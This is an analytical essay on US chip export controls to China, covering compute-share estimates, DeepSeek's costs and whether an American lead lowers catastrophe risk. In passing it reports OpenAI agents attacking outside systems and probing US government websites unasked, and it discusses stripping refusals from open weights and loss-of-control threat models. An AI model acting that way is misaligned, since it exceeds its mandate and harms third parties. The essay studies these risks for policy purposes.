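In the rule's introduction, BIS claimed that much of the renting had been illegal all along. BIS now reads "for an entity" as covering chips for a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power, and says the phrase has meant this since 2023. It invites companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. Operators in Malaysia who followed BIS's earlier advice may reasonably feel cheated, and a judge may ask why BIS let such a visible industry grow for three years.

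BIS may also lack the legal power for parts of the rule. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access, but it has not become law. BIS had urged Congress to pass the bill, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the agency thought it needed the change.

BIS may not want to enforce the rule. It announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Christopher Padilla, a former senior Commerce Department official, called this distancing unprecedented, according to UA.News. BIS still has to process the licences and investigate violations, and it can do both slowly.

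### Names and quantities, but not training runs

If data centres answer honestly, suppliers and BIS will learn which Chinese companies rent large amounts of computing power abroad, who owns them and how many chips they use. Officials have not had even this basic information. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that, without some scheme for identifying customers, the US government can't know how China uses American chips or gets round the controls.

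The information will be only as reliable as the data centres' own checks. Someone willing to fill a hall with replica servers, as prosecutors allege in the New York case, would presumably also invent a customer. A Chinese company that can no longer rent may also turn to smuggled chips or Huawei's. The operator of a rented cluster can monitor how heavily a customer uses it and cut the customer off, but neither the operator nor Washington can do that once the chips are in Shanghai.

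Like the conditions on H200 sales, the rule does little about catastrophic risk. Suppliers have to find out whether a customer is Chinese, but not whether it is training a model on virus genomes, how large the training run is, or whether anyone will test the model before publishing it. A reckless developer from a country without an arms embargo can rent 100,000 chips in Malaysia without triggering the data-centre limit, unless the developer works for a restricted company or supplies one with models.

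BIS reviews these licence applications case by case and hasn't said what it will take into account, so it could ask for more. It is accepting public comments until mid-January 2027.

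## What the controls did to Chinese computing power and AI models

In late 2026, after four years of controls, China had roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing power, but its best models were only months behind the American ones. People who think the controls work tend to cite China's small share of computing power, while those who think they failed tend to cite how close its models are. Both estimates are less precise than they sound, and neither shows what China would have had without the controls.

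### Five per cent, ten or fifteen

The lowest recent estimate, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), is that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of total AI processing power at the end of 2025, a smaller share than in earlier years. Epoch AI estimated how many chips Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei had sold, then divided them among buyers using company accounts, analysts' estimates and its own data on large data centres. The figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

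In October 2026 Epoch AI published a second estimate, based on customs records and domestic production. It counts chips by where they end up, regardless of who owns them. By this estimate, 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips made in China.

ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese developers have access to computing power equal to 2.8 million H100s from all sources, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. About 460,000 of these H100 equivalents came from legal imports, 452,000 from smuggling and 904,000 from Chinese chipmakers, and just over a million are rented abroad. A colleague instead estimated how much computing power China's models would need for training and for serving users, and got nearly the same total. The agreement is encouraging, but estimates this uncertain could also match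 by chance.

The most often quoted figures give the United States 75 per cent of AI computing power and China 15 per cent. They appear in *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a slide from the bank MUFG that credits Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, and probably come from a database of known AI supercomputers. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese entries in such data as a lower bound, because they cover only verified systems and China discloses little. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also notes that a supercomputer's location doesn't show who uses it, since customers can rent many of them remotely.

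The highest estimate of China's share comes from counting chips without adjusting for speed. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas projected 14.3 million AI chips for the United States and 4.6 million for China by the end of 2025. But 1.9 million of the projected Chinese chips were H20-class, and an H20 has less than a sixth of an H100's processing speed.

| Estimate | What it counts | Date | China's share |
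|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, by owner | Processing power, without smuggled or rented chips | End of 2025 | Just over 5% |
| Epoch AI, by location | Processing power that ended up in China | 2022 to 2026 | About 10% |
| ChinaTalk | Processing power from all sources, including rented | 2026 | About 14% |
| MUFG | Probably known AI supercomputers | 2025–26 | 15% |
| CSIS | Number of chips, United States and China only | Projected for end of 2025 | 24% |

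Estimates of China's share based on the same database can differ depending on the unit used. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's ownership data but measures the share in gigawatts, and gets about 11 per cent. The estimates probably differ partly because China's chips do less work per watt. An H100 draws up to 700 watts and an H20 up to 400, but the H100 does nearly four times as much arithmetic with the same electricity.

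A country's share of the world's AI computing power can also fall while its own computing power grows rapidly. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the world total has grown 3.3-fold each year since 2022. At that rate, a country whose share halved in a year would still end the year with 65 per cent more computing power.

Harithas thinks the thing to look at is whether China can supply one developer with enough chips, rather than the national total. The best-documented large Chinese site is Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, which has about 81,000 H100 equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. But if the chips did useful work at 30 per cent of their theoretical speed, the rate Huawei has reported for a much smaller cluster, the site could complete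 the training run of $10^{26}$ operations from the first section in about seven weeks. China could therefore train a very large model even with far less total computing power than the United States.

Converting Huawei's Ascend chips into H100 equivalents overstates their value for training. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that three to five Ascend chips can replace one of Nvidia's best when running a finished model, but that training takes eight to ten, because delays and failures spread through a cluster whose chips have to work in step.

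### The gap between models

On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one scale, Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months between 2023 and the start of 2026, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as level with the G7 countries and their partners in AI models, but rates the G7 group as dominant in chips and cloud computing.

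An index like Epoch AI's compares models that the public can use, so if an American company keeps a stronger model to itself for several months, the real gap is wider than the published one. A developer can also tune a model to do well on familiar tests. The British result is less vague than a general index because it concerns a specific, dangerous skill, but it covers only that skill and two models. Neither comparison measures how many copies of a model a country can run.

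Some people use the gap between open-weight and closed models as a stand-in for the gap between China and the United States. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Stanford finding that the gap between open-weight and closed models had shrunk from 8 per cent to 1.7 per cent on some tests. The stand-in is reasonable up to a point, because China's leading developers mostly publish their weights and America's mostly don't. But there are American open models too, and a difference of 1.7 points can hide a large difference in ability when both models score near the top of the scale.

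### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered

In December 2024 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, released a model called V3. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Many people in the West took the two models as proof that export controls had failed, because DeepSeek had apparently matched leading American models for $5.6 million.

DeepSeek's technical report gives a narrower account. As OKDIARIO's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* explains, the company trained V3 on 2,048 H800s for a total of nearly 2.8 million chip-hours. The run therefore took

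$$\frac{2{,}800{,}000}{2{,}048} \approx 1{,}370 \text{ hours},$$

or about 57 days. The $5.6 million is those chip-hours priced at a rent of $2 each. It covers the final training run and leaves out the earlier research and failed experiments. A rental price also doesn't include the cost of buying thousands of chips or paying the people who design the model. If the final run is a fifth or less of all the computing a project needs, as Cunningham thinks is typical, V3's computing alone would have cost at least $28 million.

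This was still a cheap model. V3 is a "mixture of experts", which means that the model has many specialised parts and uses only a few of them for each word. It has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A standard approximation is six operations for each active weight and each token, so the run needed about

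$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, a thirtieth of a $10^{26}$ run. DeepSeek's engineers also did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits and had the chips calculate while they exchanged data, which made up for the H800's slow links.

DeepSeek's success is poor evidence about the effect of the controls imposed from October 2023 onwards. V3 shows how much a talented team could do with the H800, which needed no licence until then. It is a much weaker guide to what a developer limited to H20s and Huawei chips could do.

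Nobody outside DeepSeek seems to know which chips it used to train V4, its 2026 model. DeepSeek said it had adapted V4 to Huawei's chips, and Reuters reported that it had done some of the training on them. But "training" includes both the long initial run and the later refinement, which takes less computing power. Cunningham concludes that the evidence doesn't establish that DeepSeek did the initial run on Huawei's chips.

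### Liang Wenfeng on the shortage of chips

Before DeepSeek became famous, its founder, Liang, said in a 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

A much fuller account emerged in July 2026, when a leaked transcript of Liang Wenfeng's four-hour meeting with investors that May spread on Chinese social media. DeepSeek did not confirm the transcript, according to Feng's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (2026). EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) reports that a Chinese newspaper said an institution involved in the investment had verified the record the newspaper obtained.

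In the transcript, Liang says that American developers are ahead because they have more computing power, and that talent isn't the bottleneck. He puts DeepSeek's own supply at about 20,000 chips of the H100's generation. By Epoch AI's comparison, Colossus 2 has well over a million H100 equivalents. Liang says that DeepSeek can support only models of around ten billion weights (TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026)). He presumably means active weights. A model with 800 billion active weights would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, or 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips. According to Spider's Web's *DeepSeek miał być wart 74 mld dol. Jeden wyciek zmienił wszystko* (2026), he also says the shortage limits experiments and makes it harder to keep good staff.

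Liang was asking for money to buy chips, so he had a reason to stress how few he had. But ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports him saying that DeepSeek needed Huawei's chips less than its rivals did because it could "acquire some noncompliant chips". If the transcript is genuine, that admission suggests he was not choosing his words for the public.

Liang also describes two problems that lifting the export controls would not fix. In the part translated in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, he attributes DeepSeek's weakness in the last stage of training mainly to a lack of carefully labelled data. American companies started collecting this data earlier, and he says that neither money nor chips now limit how fast DeepSeek can catch up. He also thinks China has far too many companies building the same kind of model, which spreads its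 resources thin.

### How a large gap in chips becomes a short gap in time

Simple mathematics helps explain how China can be only seven months behind with a tenth of the world's computing power.

Suppose developers' computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, like the world's stock of chips. Suppose also that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, which is an assumption but not an extreme one. Together these multiply what a developer can achieve by a factor $g$ of about 10 each year. If a follower has equally good methods but only $1/R$ of the leader's computing power, it reaches the leader's present level after

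$$\text{delay} = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g} \text{ years}.$$

With 72 per cent of computing power in the United States and 10 per cent in China, $R$ is about 7 and the calculated delay is about ten months. This is fairly close to the measured average, although developers don't share their countries' chips equally and the match is partly luck.

The formula also implies that halving China's computing power would add only about 3.6 months to the delay. A control could therefore be very effective at denying chips but seem to fail when judged by model scores. If progress slowed to $g = 3$, the same halving would add more than seven months.

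National shares of computing power may understate DeepSeek's disadvantage in chips. A rival with fifty times as many chips should be about 20 months ahead by this reasoning, more than the largest gap on Epoch AI's index. If Liang's figure of 20,000 chips is right, DeepSeek must get some of its ability from something other than its own computing power.

Better methods could make up for having fewer chips. A developer that gets the same result with a third of the computing power has, in effect, three times as many chips. But the advantage lasts only until rivals learn the method. DeepSeek published a good deal of what it did, so an American company can apply the same ideas on a much larger cluster.

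A developer can also reduce the computing it needs by training on a rival's outputs, which is called distillation. Suppose a leading model needs a thousand attempts to find a correct proof of some theorem. A follower that obtains the proof can train on it without running the other 999 attempts. Repeated over millions of problems, this transfers skills that took the leader a great deal of computing to discover, and none of that computing appears in the follower's total. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had used its models this way. The method works best for catching up, since a developer can't copy answers that no rival has produced.

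Neither shortcut gives the follower more chips, so it can still run fewer experiments at once, serve fewer customers and operate fewer copies of its model than the leader, even when each copy is as good. This may not severely limit DeepSeek yet. Cunningham calculates that the 16,000 chips Huawei reportedly allocated to the company could meet current user demand and handle much of the work of refining its models, leaving its Nvidia chips free for the first stage of training.

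### China without the controls

The effect of the controls can't be measured directly, because it depends on what would have happened if China had been free to buy chips since 2022. China might have bought millions of Nvidia's best chips, or Beijing might have restricted purchases to protect Huawei, as it did with the H200.

The licence applications for 3.4 million chips give a rough idea of how many chips Chinese companies wanted. If all of them had arrived, they would have more than doubled the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates China has from all sources and, by the formula above, shortened China's delay by about four months. The applicants may well have asked for more than they needed because they expected to get less. Still, the applications are hard to reconcile with the idea that the controls made no difference to China's supply.

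Without export controls, a lack of money would also have limited Chinese companies' chip purchases. Epoch AI reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. ByteDance and Alibaba can pay for chips out of their other businesses, but a start-up with few paying customers would have struggled to match American spending.

McGuire makes the strongest case that the controls slowed China. He calculated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. He infers that this would help Chinese laboratories close the gap with American models. The calculation is sound if his forecasts for Huawei are roughly right. The inference is weaker, because even a large increase in chips may shorten China's lag only slightly.

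The claim that the controls spurred efficiency has good support in particular cases. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained a model with 1.6 trillion weights on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. The company stored common patterns of words in a large table to save calculation, and divided the work among the chips in six ways. Cunningham estimates that the run took about $10^{25}$ operations. He finds Meituan's account plausible, though nobody can verify it independently and the model falls short of the best ones. Engineers with plenty of Nvidia chips would have had no reason to solve some of these problems. Liang likewise says that American companies don't develop the skill of cutting costs because they don't have to.

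DeepSeek competes on price, so it would have wanted cheap models even without the controls. Being forced to economise also doesn't mean that it benefited overall, because an engineer who spends six months getting round slow links between chips might have spent them on something more useful.

Huawei's executives have made the boldest claims that the controls did little. In 2025 one of them said that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American limits and that China's models rivalled America's, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Huawei has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells those chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicted that Chinese developers would keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years, largely because of the software. Liang's search for noncompliant chips suggests that this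 prediction was right.

The controls very probably left China with much less computing power than it would otherwise have had, and probably delayed its models by months rather than years. They also pushed its engineers to use computing power more efficiently, but it's unclear whether that made up for much of the loss.

Rental prices could help show whether the shortage is real. If it is, renting an H100 for an hour should cost more in China than in America, after allowing for electricity and taxes. Testing the efficiency claim would require knowing how much computation was used to train Chinese and American models that came out in the same month with similar scores, but American companies rarely publish this figure. Comparing a new Chinese model with an old American one proves little, because everyone's methods improve over time.

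The remote-access rule's February 2027 deadline for existing data centres may also provide a natural experiment. If a lack of computing power is what holds Chinese developers back, those who relied on rented chips should fall behind those who didn't, unless they find another supply.

### What developers copied after each new rule

Jin and colleagues tried to work around the missing comparison by studying short periods around four American policy announcements: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. For the five weeks on either side of each, they counted how often people on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, "forked" a project, meaning they copied it to their own account to use or change.

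Chinese developers might have copied more after an announcement just because they were busier in general, so the researchers compared the change in China with the change in the United States, and language-model projects with other projects. Forks (copies) of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week in the Chinese group and 0.012 in the American one. The difference, 0.131, is about one extra copy a week for every eight projects.

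They also found that after October 2022 Chinese researchers wrote more papers, relative to Americans, on making models smaller and cheaper to run. They describe these results as associations and don't claim that the controls caused them.

The caution is justified, because the study has several weak points. It has no data on where GitHub's users live, so it assigns activity up to a certain hour of the day to China and later activity to the United States. If the hours are in universal time, as in GitHub's public records, the "Chinese" part of the day includes the European working day and the New York morning. DeepSeek released V3 within five weeks of the December 2024 rule, and people would have rushed to copy it whatever BIS had done. The research comparison counts papers, so it would show a rise in nearly every topic if Chinese scientists were simply publishing more about AI.

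Most importantly for AI risk, a fork records only a programmer's decision to use published work, so it doesn't show why a company published a model.

### Scarcity and the decision to publish weights

A shortage of chips gives a developer reasons to publish its models. A company that can't serve millions of foreign users can let them run the model on their own chips, and still become widely known. Outside programmers will improve the model for free. Customers who don't want to send data to a Chinese company may be happy to run its model on their own computers.

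But Chinese developers already had other reasons to release open models. The Chinese government had encouraged open technology since at least 2015, as Jin and colleagues describe. Alibaba published more than 100 models in its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024, although it could afford more chips than most Chinese developers. Meta published Llama 2 even though export controls didn't limit its access to chips. DeepSeek chose to release open models before it had raised outside money. Feng reports that Liang presents open models and low prices as part of a philosophy of "restraint", and the company earns money by running its models for businesses that don't want to run them themselves.

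DeepSeek started in 2023, after the first controls, so it has no record from before them to compare with. Z.ai and Moonshot, two other Chinese start-ups, moved from a mixture of open and closed models towards open ones. Chip scarcity may have influenced them, but so may DeepSeek's success. The controls probably encouraged Chinese companies to release open models, a practice they would have adopted anyway, but the size of the effect is hard to judge.

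Even a small push could matter for misuse. A company that runs a closed model can refuse dangerous requests and cut off customers who keep making them. Once the weights are public, anyone with the right skills can train the model to stop refusing and run it privately. Jin and colleagues found that the best versions modified by outsiders repeatedly matched or beat the official release on standard tests, so the developer's safety tests may not describe the model people actually use.

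A model's size offers some protection against misuse. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each would fill the memory of 35 H100s. That is too much for a hobbyist's computer, but a criminal group could rent the five eight-GPU servers needed to hold them.

If the British figures hold for open Chinese models in general, a dangerous cyber skill could be available for anyone to download four to seven months after it appears in a closed American model. Controls that lengthen this delay give defenders more time to repair their software, but controls leave them less time if they lead a developer to publish a model it would have kept closed, and tightening the rules later can't undo the release. Developers' attitudes also matter. ChinaTalk notes that in four hours of questions about DeepSeek's plans to build AGI, the possible dangers never came up.

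## Whether a larger American lead lowers the risk of catastrophe

Delaying Chinese models by a few months makes the world safer only if someone uses the extra time well. American developers could spend it testing and securing their own models, or they could continue at full speed and extend their lead. The safety case for chip controls depends on them doing at least some of the testing.

### A lead that can be cashed in

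Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known version of the argument in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to begin improving itself at great speed, in an "intelligence explosion", and become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), he wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argued that the United States could "cash in" part of that lead by putting extra work into alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

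Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made a similar argument for about as long. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wanted democracies to seek an advantage in AI, even a temporary one, partly by keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. After DeepSeek's success, he wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls were "even more existentially important" than before. When ChinaTalk asked how he reconciled this with years of warnings about races, he answered that the two weren't really opposed, and that he worried about the United States and China being equally matched. Presumably he meant that a clear leader can slow down without falling behind, while evenly matched developers can't.

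In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called the controls a "major contributor" to the American lead and asked for tighter ones. He also compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. Such a military advantage is a reason to want a lead whether or not anyone uses the lead to improve safety.

In September, Amodei (2026) asked the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He did so because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems that summer without being asked to. He thought "an extra year or two" of alignment work before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

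In the same essay, Amodei asked governments not to sell China advanced chips, to crack down on smuggling and to stop Chinese companies from copying American models without permission, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. He urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", nearly the same words Sullivan used in 2022. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he backed limits on chipmaking equipment too. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, so the slowdown in his plan depends on the chip controls. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wanted Washington to work with Beijing on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He called stopping AI development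 altogether infeasible and undesirable.

Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and Moonshot for customers, so it benefits when they are short of chips. This is a reason to look for evidence from people who don't sell AI, though it doesn't make Amodei's argument wrong.

Controls might also lower the number of developers at the frontier. Developers disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious of them can decide the outcome for everyone, a problem that Rendall and colleagues call the "unilateralist's curse". In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei counted three to five American companies that could make models at or near the frontier, and one Chinese company. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of six developers has an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is

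$$1 - 0.95^6 \approx 26\%,$$

and removing the Chinese company lowers it to about 23 per cent. That's worth having, but most of the risk in this example was American all along.

### How much time a lead can buy

Suppose the leader is $L$ months ahead and slows to a fraction $r$ of the follower's speed. The follower draws level after $T$ months, when

$$rT + L = T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T = \frac{L}{1-r}.$$

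By then the leader has taken $T$ months to make progress that would have taken $rT$ months at its original speed, so it has gained $T - rT = L$ months. This gain doesn't depend on $r$. A leader seven months ahead can stop completely for seven months or go at half speed for fourteen, and either way it gets seven extra months before the follower catches up.

The American lead on public models averaged roughly seven months in recent years, less than the year or two that Amodei wants. By the formula in the previous section, halving China's computing power would add about 3.6 months, leaving the lead still under a year.

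But the calculation assumes that the follower keeps its speed when the leader slows down. Chinese developers might slow down too, because they depend partly on American progress, through distillation and published research. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its developers had nobody to follow. If American companies held each new model back for six months, Chinese companies would also lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change.

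On those figures, copying American advances saves China about seven months. By the same formula, cutting China's computing power to a quarter would delay it by the same amount. Someone who wants the United States to have a lead it can use should therefore care about copying at least as much as about chips.

The leader can also slow its work on stronger models without stopping it. If it moves half its chips from that work to safety research, its lead shrinks by the same 3.6 months and then holds steady. With a seven-month lead, it could move nearly three quarters of its chips without falling behind. This estimate is generous, because developers also need chips for the experiments that produce better methods. Still, even a modest lead could in principle allow far more safety research, but it is doubtful whether anyone would choose to use it this way.

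### Trading safety for speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied that choice in a short mathematical paper from 2016, *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, each team has a level of ability and chooses how much safety to apply, from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first very powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that no disaster follows.

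A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at $1 - e$, where $e$ is "enmity". When $e = 0$, the team doesn't care who wins safely, and when $e = 1$, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's abilities, with the leader ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$ and wins, the follower gets $(1-e)s$ on average. To overtake, the follower must cut its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$, which then becomes its chance of a good outcome. It holds back as long as

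$$(1-e)s \ge s - \Delta, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the follower to overtake, so it chooses

$$s = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\Delta}{e}\right).$$

Export controls presumably increase the American lead, but they may also increase enmity. In the table, the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5 before controls, and controls are assumed to raise the lead to 0.5.

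| Case | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Controls, same enmity | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0% |
| Controls, enmity rises by two thirds | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Controls, enmity doubles | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 50% |

Controls make a disaster less likely as long as they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase the enmity. In the last row, they make a disaster more likely even though the lead grows.

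The enmity in the formula is the follower's. The leader's own enmity doesn't matter, because the leader prefers to win in any case and is only deciding how cautious it can be without losing. If China is the follower, the enmity depends on how much Chinese leaders would dread an American victory. An American official who wants the controls to improve safety therefore has a practical reason to care how Chinese leaders view the controls.

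The result also depends on the formula's assumption that the follower gives up safety only when it gains something by doing so. If the follower instead abandons all caution whatever the leader does, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows, which is 0.3 without controls and 0.5 with them. Enmity then has no effect, so the controls help even if they double it. Someone who accepts the model can therefore still favour the controls if they think China is already racing without caution, but has to worry about provoking China if they think it is holding back.

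### What more rivals and more information do

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams can make a disaster more likely, which supports the hope that fewer developers would be safer. In their model, if each team's ability is a random number between 0 and 1, all abilities are public, and enmity is 1, the winner's safety equals the gap between the best two teams. That gap averages a third with two teams and a sixth with five, so the winner's average safety is half as high with five teams as with two.

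They also found, to their surprise, that information adds to the danger. If two teams know nothing about either team's ability, each does best to choose a safety level of 0.5. When both teams' abilities are public, the average safety level falls to a third. A team that knows its rival is close behind chooses less safety, and the extra safety chosen by the occasional team with a huge lead doesn't offset this.

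The model implies that every careful estimate of Chinese chips makes the race slightly more dangerous, but it leaves out too much to be taken literally. It omits treaties, and governments that want to agree on limits have to know what the other side has. It also omits war, theft of the leader's work, and teams that want to be safe but don't know how. It treats the race as a single contest with one permanent winner, although companies have so far overtaken each other repeatedly. It also relies on a value for enmity between 0 and 1, which nobody can measure. The model is useful mainly for showing that a larger lead doesn't necessarily mean a safer leader.

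### What developers have done with their leads

Anthropic's own policy now reflects the lead-time argument. Until February 2026, the company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This supports part of Aschenbrenner's reasoning, since at least one developer openly treats a lead as necessary for a pause. It also shows that the commitment to pause is weak when a rival is close.

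OpenAI and Anthropic later paused some of their work anyway. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks. According to its own account, *Path to Astra*, it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28. At the end of the month Anthropic reported that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September the Associated Press reported a wider pause at OpenAI after the company's agents had probed US government websites. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for October because of internal safety tests.

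So frontier companies will accept delays when something has gone badly wrong. But two weeks is about 7 per cent of a seven-month lead. These delays were also reactions to accidents and failed tests, whereas Aschenbrenner had in mind a leader that deliberately slows down before an accident.

Another problem for the argument is that OpenAI and Anthropic paused work while each had the other close behind, so a comfortable lead evidently wasn't necessary. Companies have many other reasons to stop, including fear of lawsuits, angry customers and regulators. A lead over China may have made the decision easier, but nothing in these episodes shows that it did.

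In his November essay, Amodei says that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Outsiders cannot easily check how large these sacrifices were. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for the race to slow down.

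The federal government has been less willing to slow down. President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying that the United States had to stay ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins". In September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that, according to Amodei, recommends steps similar to his own proposal for outside evaluators. Companies can take the recommended steps without delaying development.

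When the administration did give up some of the lead, it did so for money. It approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds, although few of the chips arrived. A government that has a lead can use it for whatever it values most.

### The rival across town

OpenAI and Anthropic would still be racing if China had no chips at all, because the companies most likely to overtake either of them next month are not Chinese. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto's commentary on Amodei's September essay, describes a frontier dominated by those two firms. Karpf sees companies "in an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash".

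In the race model, the leader's safety depends on its gap to the runner-up. Suppose that one American company is a month ahead of another and seven months ahead of China. Tighter controls might extend the national lead that politicians talk about from seven months to ten, but the leading company could still slow down by only a month before its American rival caught up.

American companies could agree to use their lead to slow down together. Chinese developers would then be the only ones who might overtake them, so the full seven months would be available. Amodei's plan depends on such an agreement, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have all expressed support. But Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need the government's help, presumably because competition law makes it risky for rivals to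 agree to hold back their products. The government, which would have to provide that help, has itself refused to slow down.

A bigger lead over China is mostly unusable for safety without such an agreement or a law that binds every American developer. Export controls make domestic restraint easier, which is a real benefit, but they do nothing to bring it about. Amodei himself described them in June as one of several measures that preserve options for later, and wrote that these measures "are not enough".

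### The case against trying to win

Rendall and colleagues think the United States should avoid a race to superintelligence altogether because it might lose, the race might start a war, and whoever wins might lose control of the AI. They are most concerned with loss of control when they discuss Aschenbrenner. Building powerful AI carelessly is faster than building it safely, so a race rewards competitors who skip safety work. A race also leaves less time for alignment research and makes the two countries less likely to share what they learn.

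They find several hidden assumptions in his plan:

- China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first.
- The United States would then have to pressure China into accepting its safety rules, or else disarm it at a tolerable cost.
- The American government would have to want such rules. Rendall and colleagues think that the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment.
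- Americans would have to trust their own leaders with a monopoly on superintelligence, which could help a dictator at home as easily as one abroad.

The assumption about what the government wants looks weakest, given the record of 2026, but the government's aims may also be the easiest thing to change. A different president could take alignment seriously and would then welcome a lead, but it's much harder to imagine one who could eliminate the risk of war or of a domestic dictator.

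Two researchers at MIRI, the institute that wants governments to be able to stop AI development, reach a similar conclusion from a longer list. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider an American national project that races to build advanced AI and then controls its development worldwide, a scenario they base partly on Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's writing. The project has to keep its lead, keep dangerous abilities from terrorists, avoid war, get past technical limits, avoid building a misaligned system, turn its advantage into a decisive one and avoid a power grab at home. If each of those seven steps had a 90 per cent chance of success and they were independent, the whole plan would work 48 per cent of the time. (They aren't independent, so the true figure could be a good deal higher.)

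Barnett and Scher also rate how much of each danger remains on four possible paths.

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as now | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

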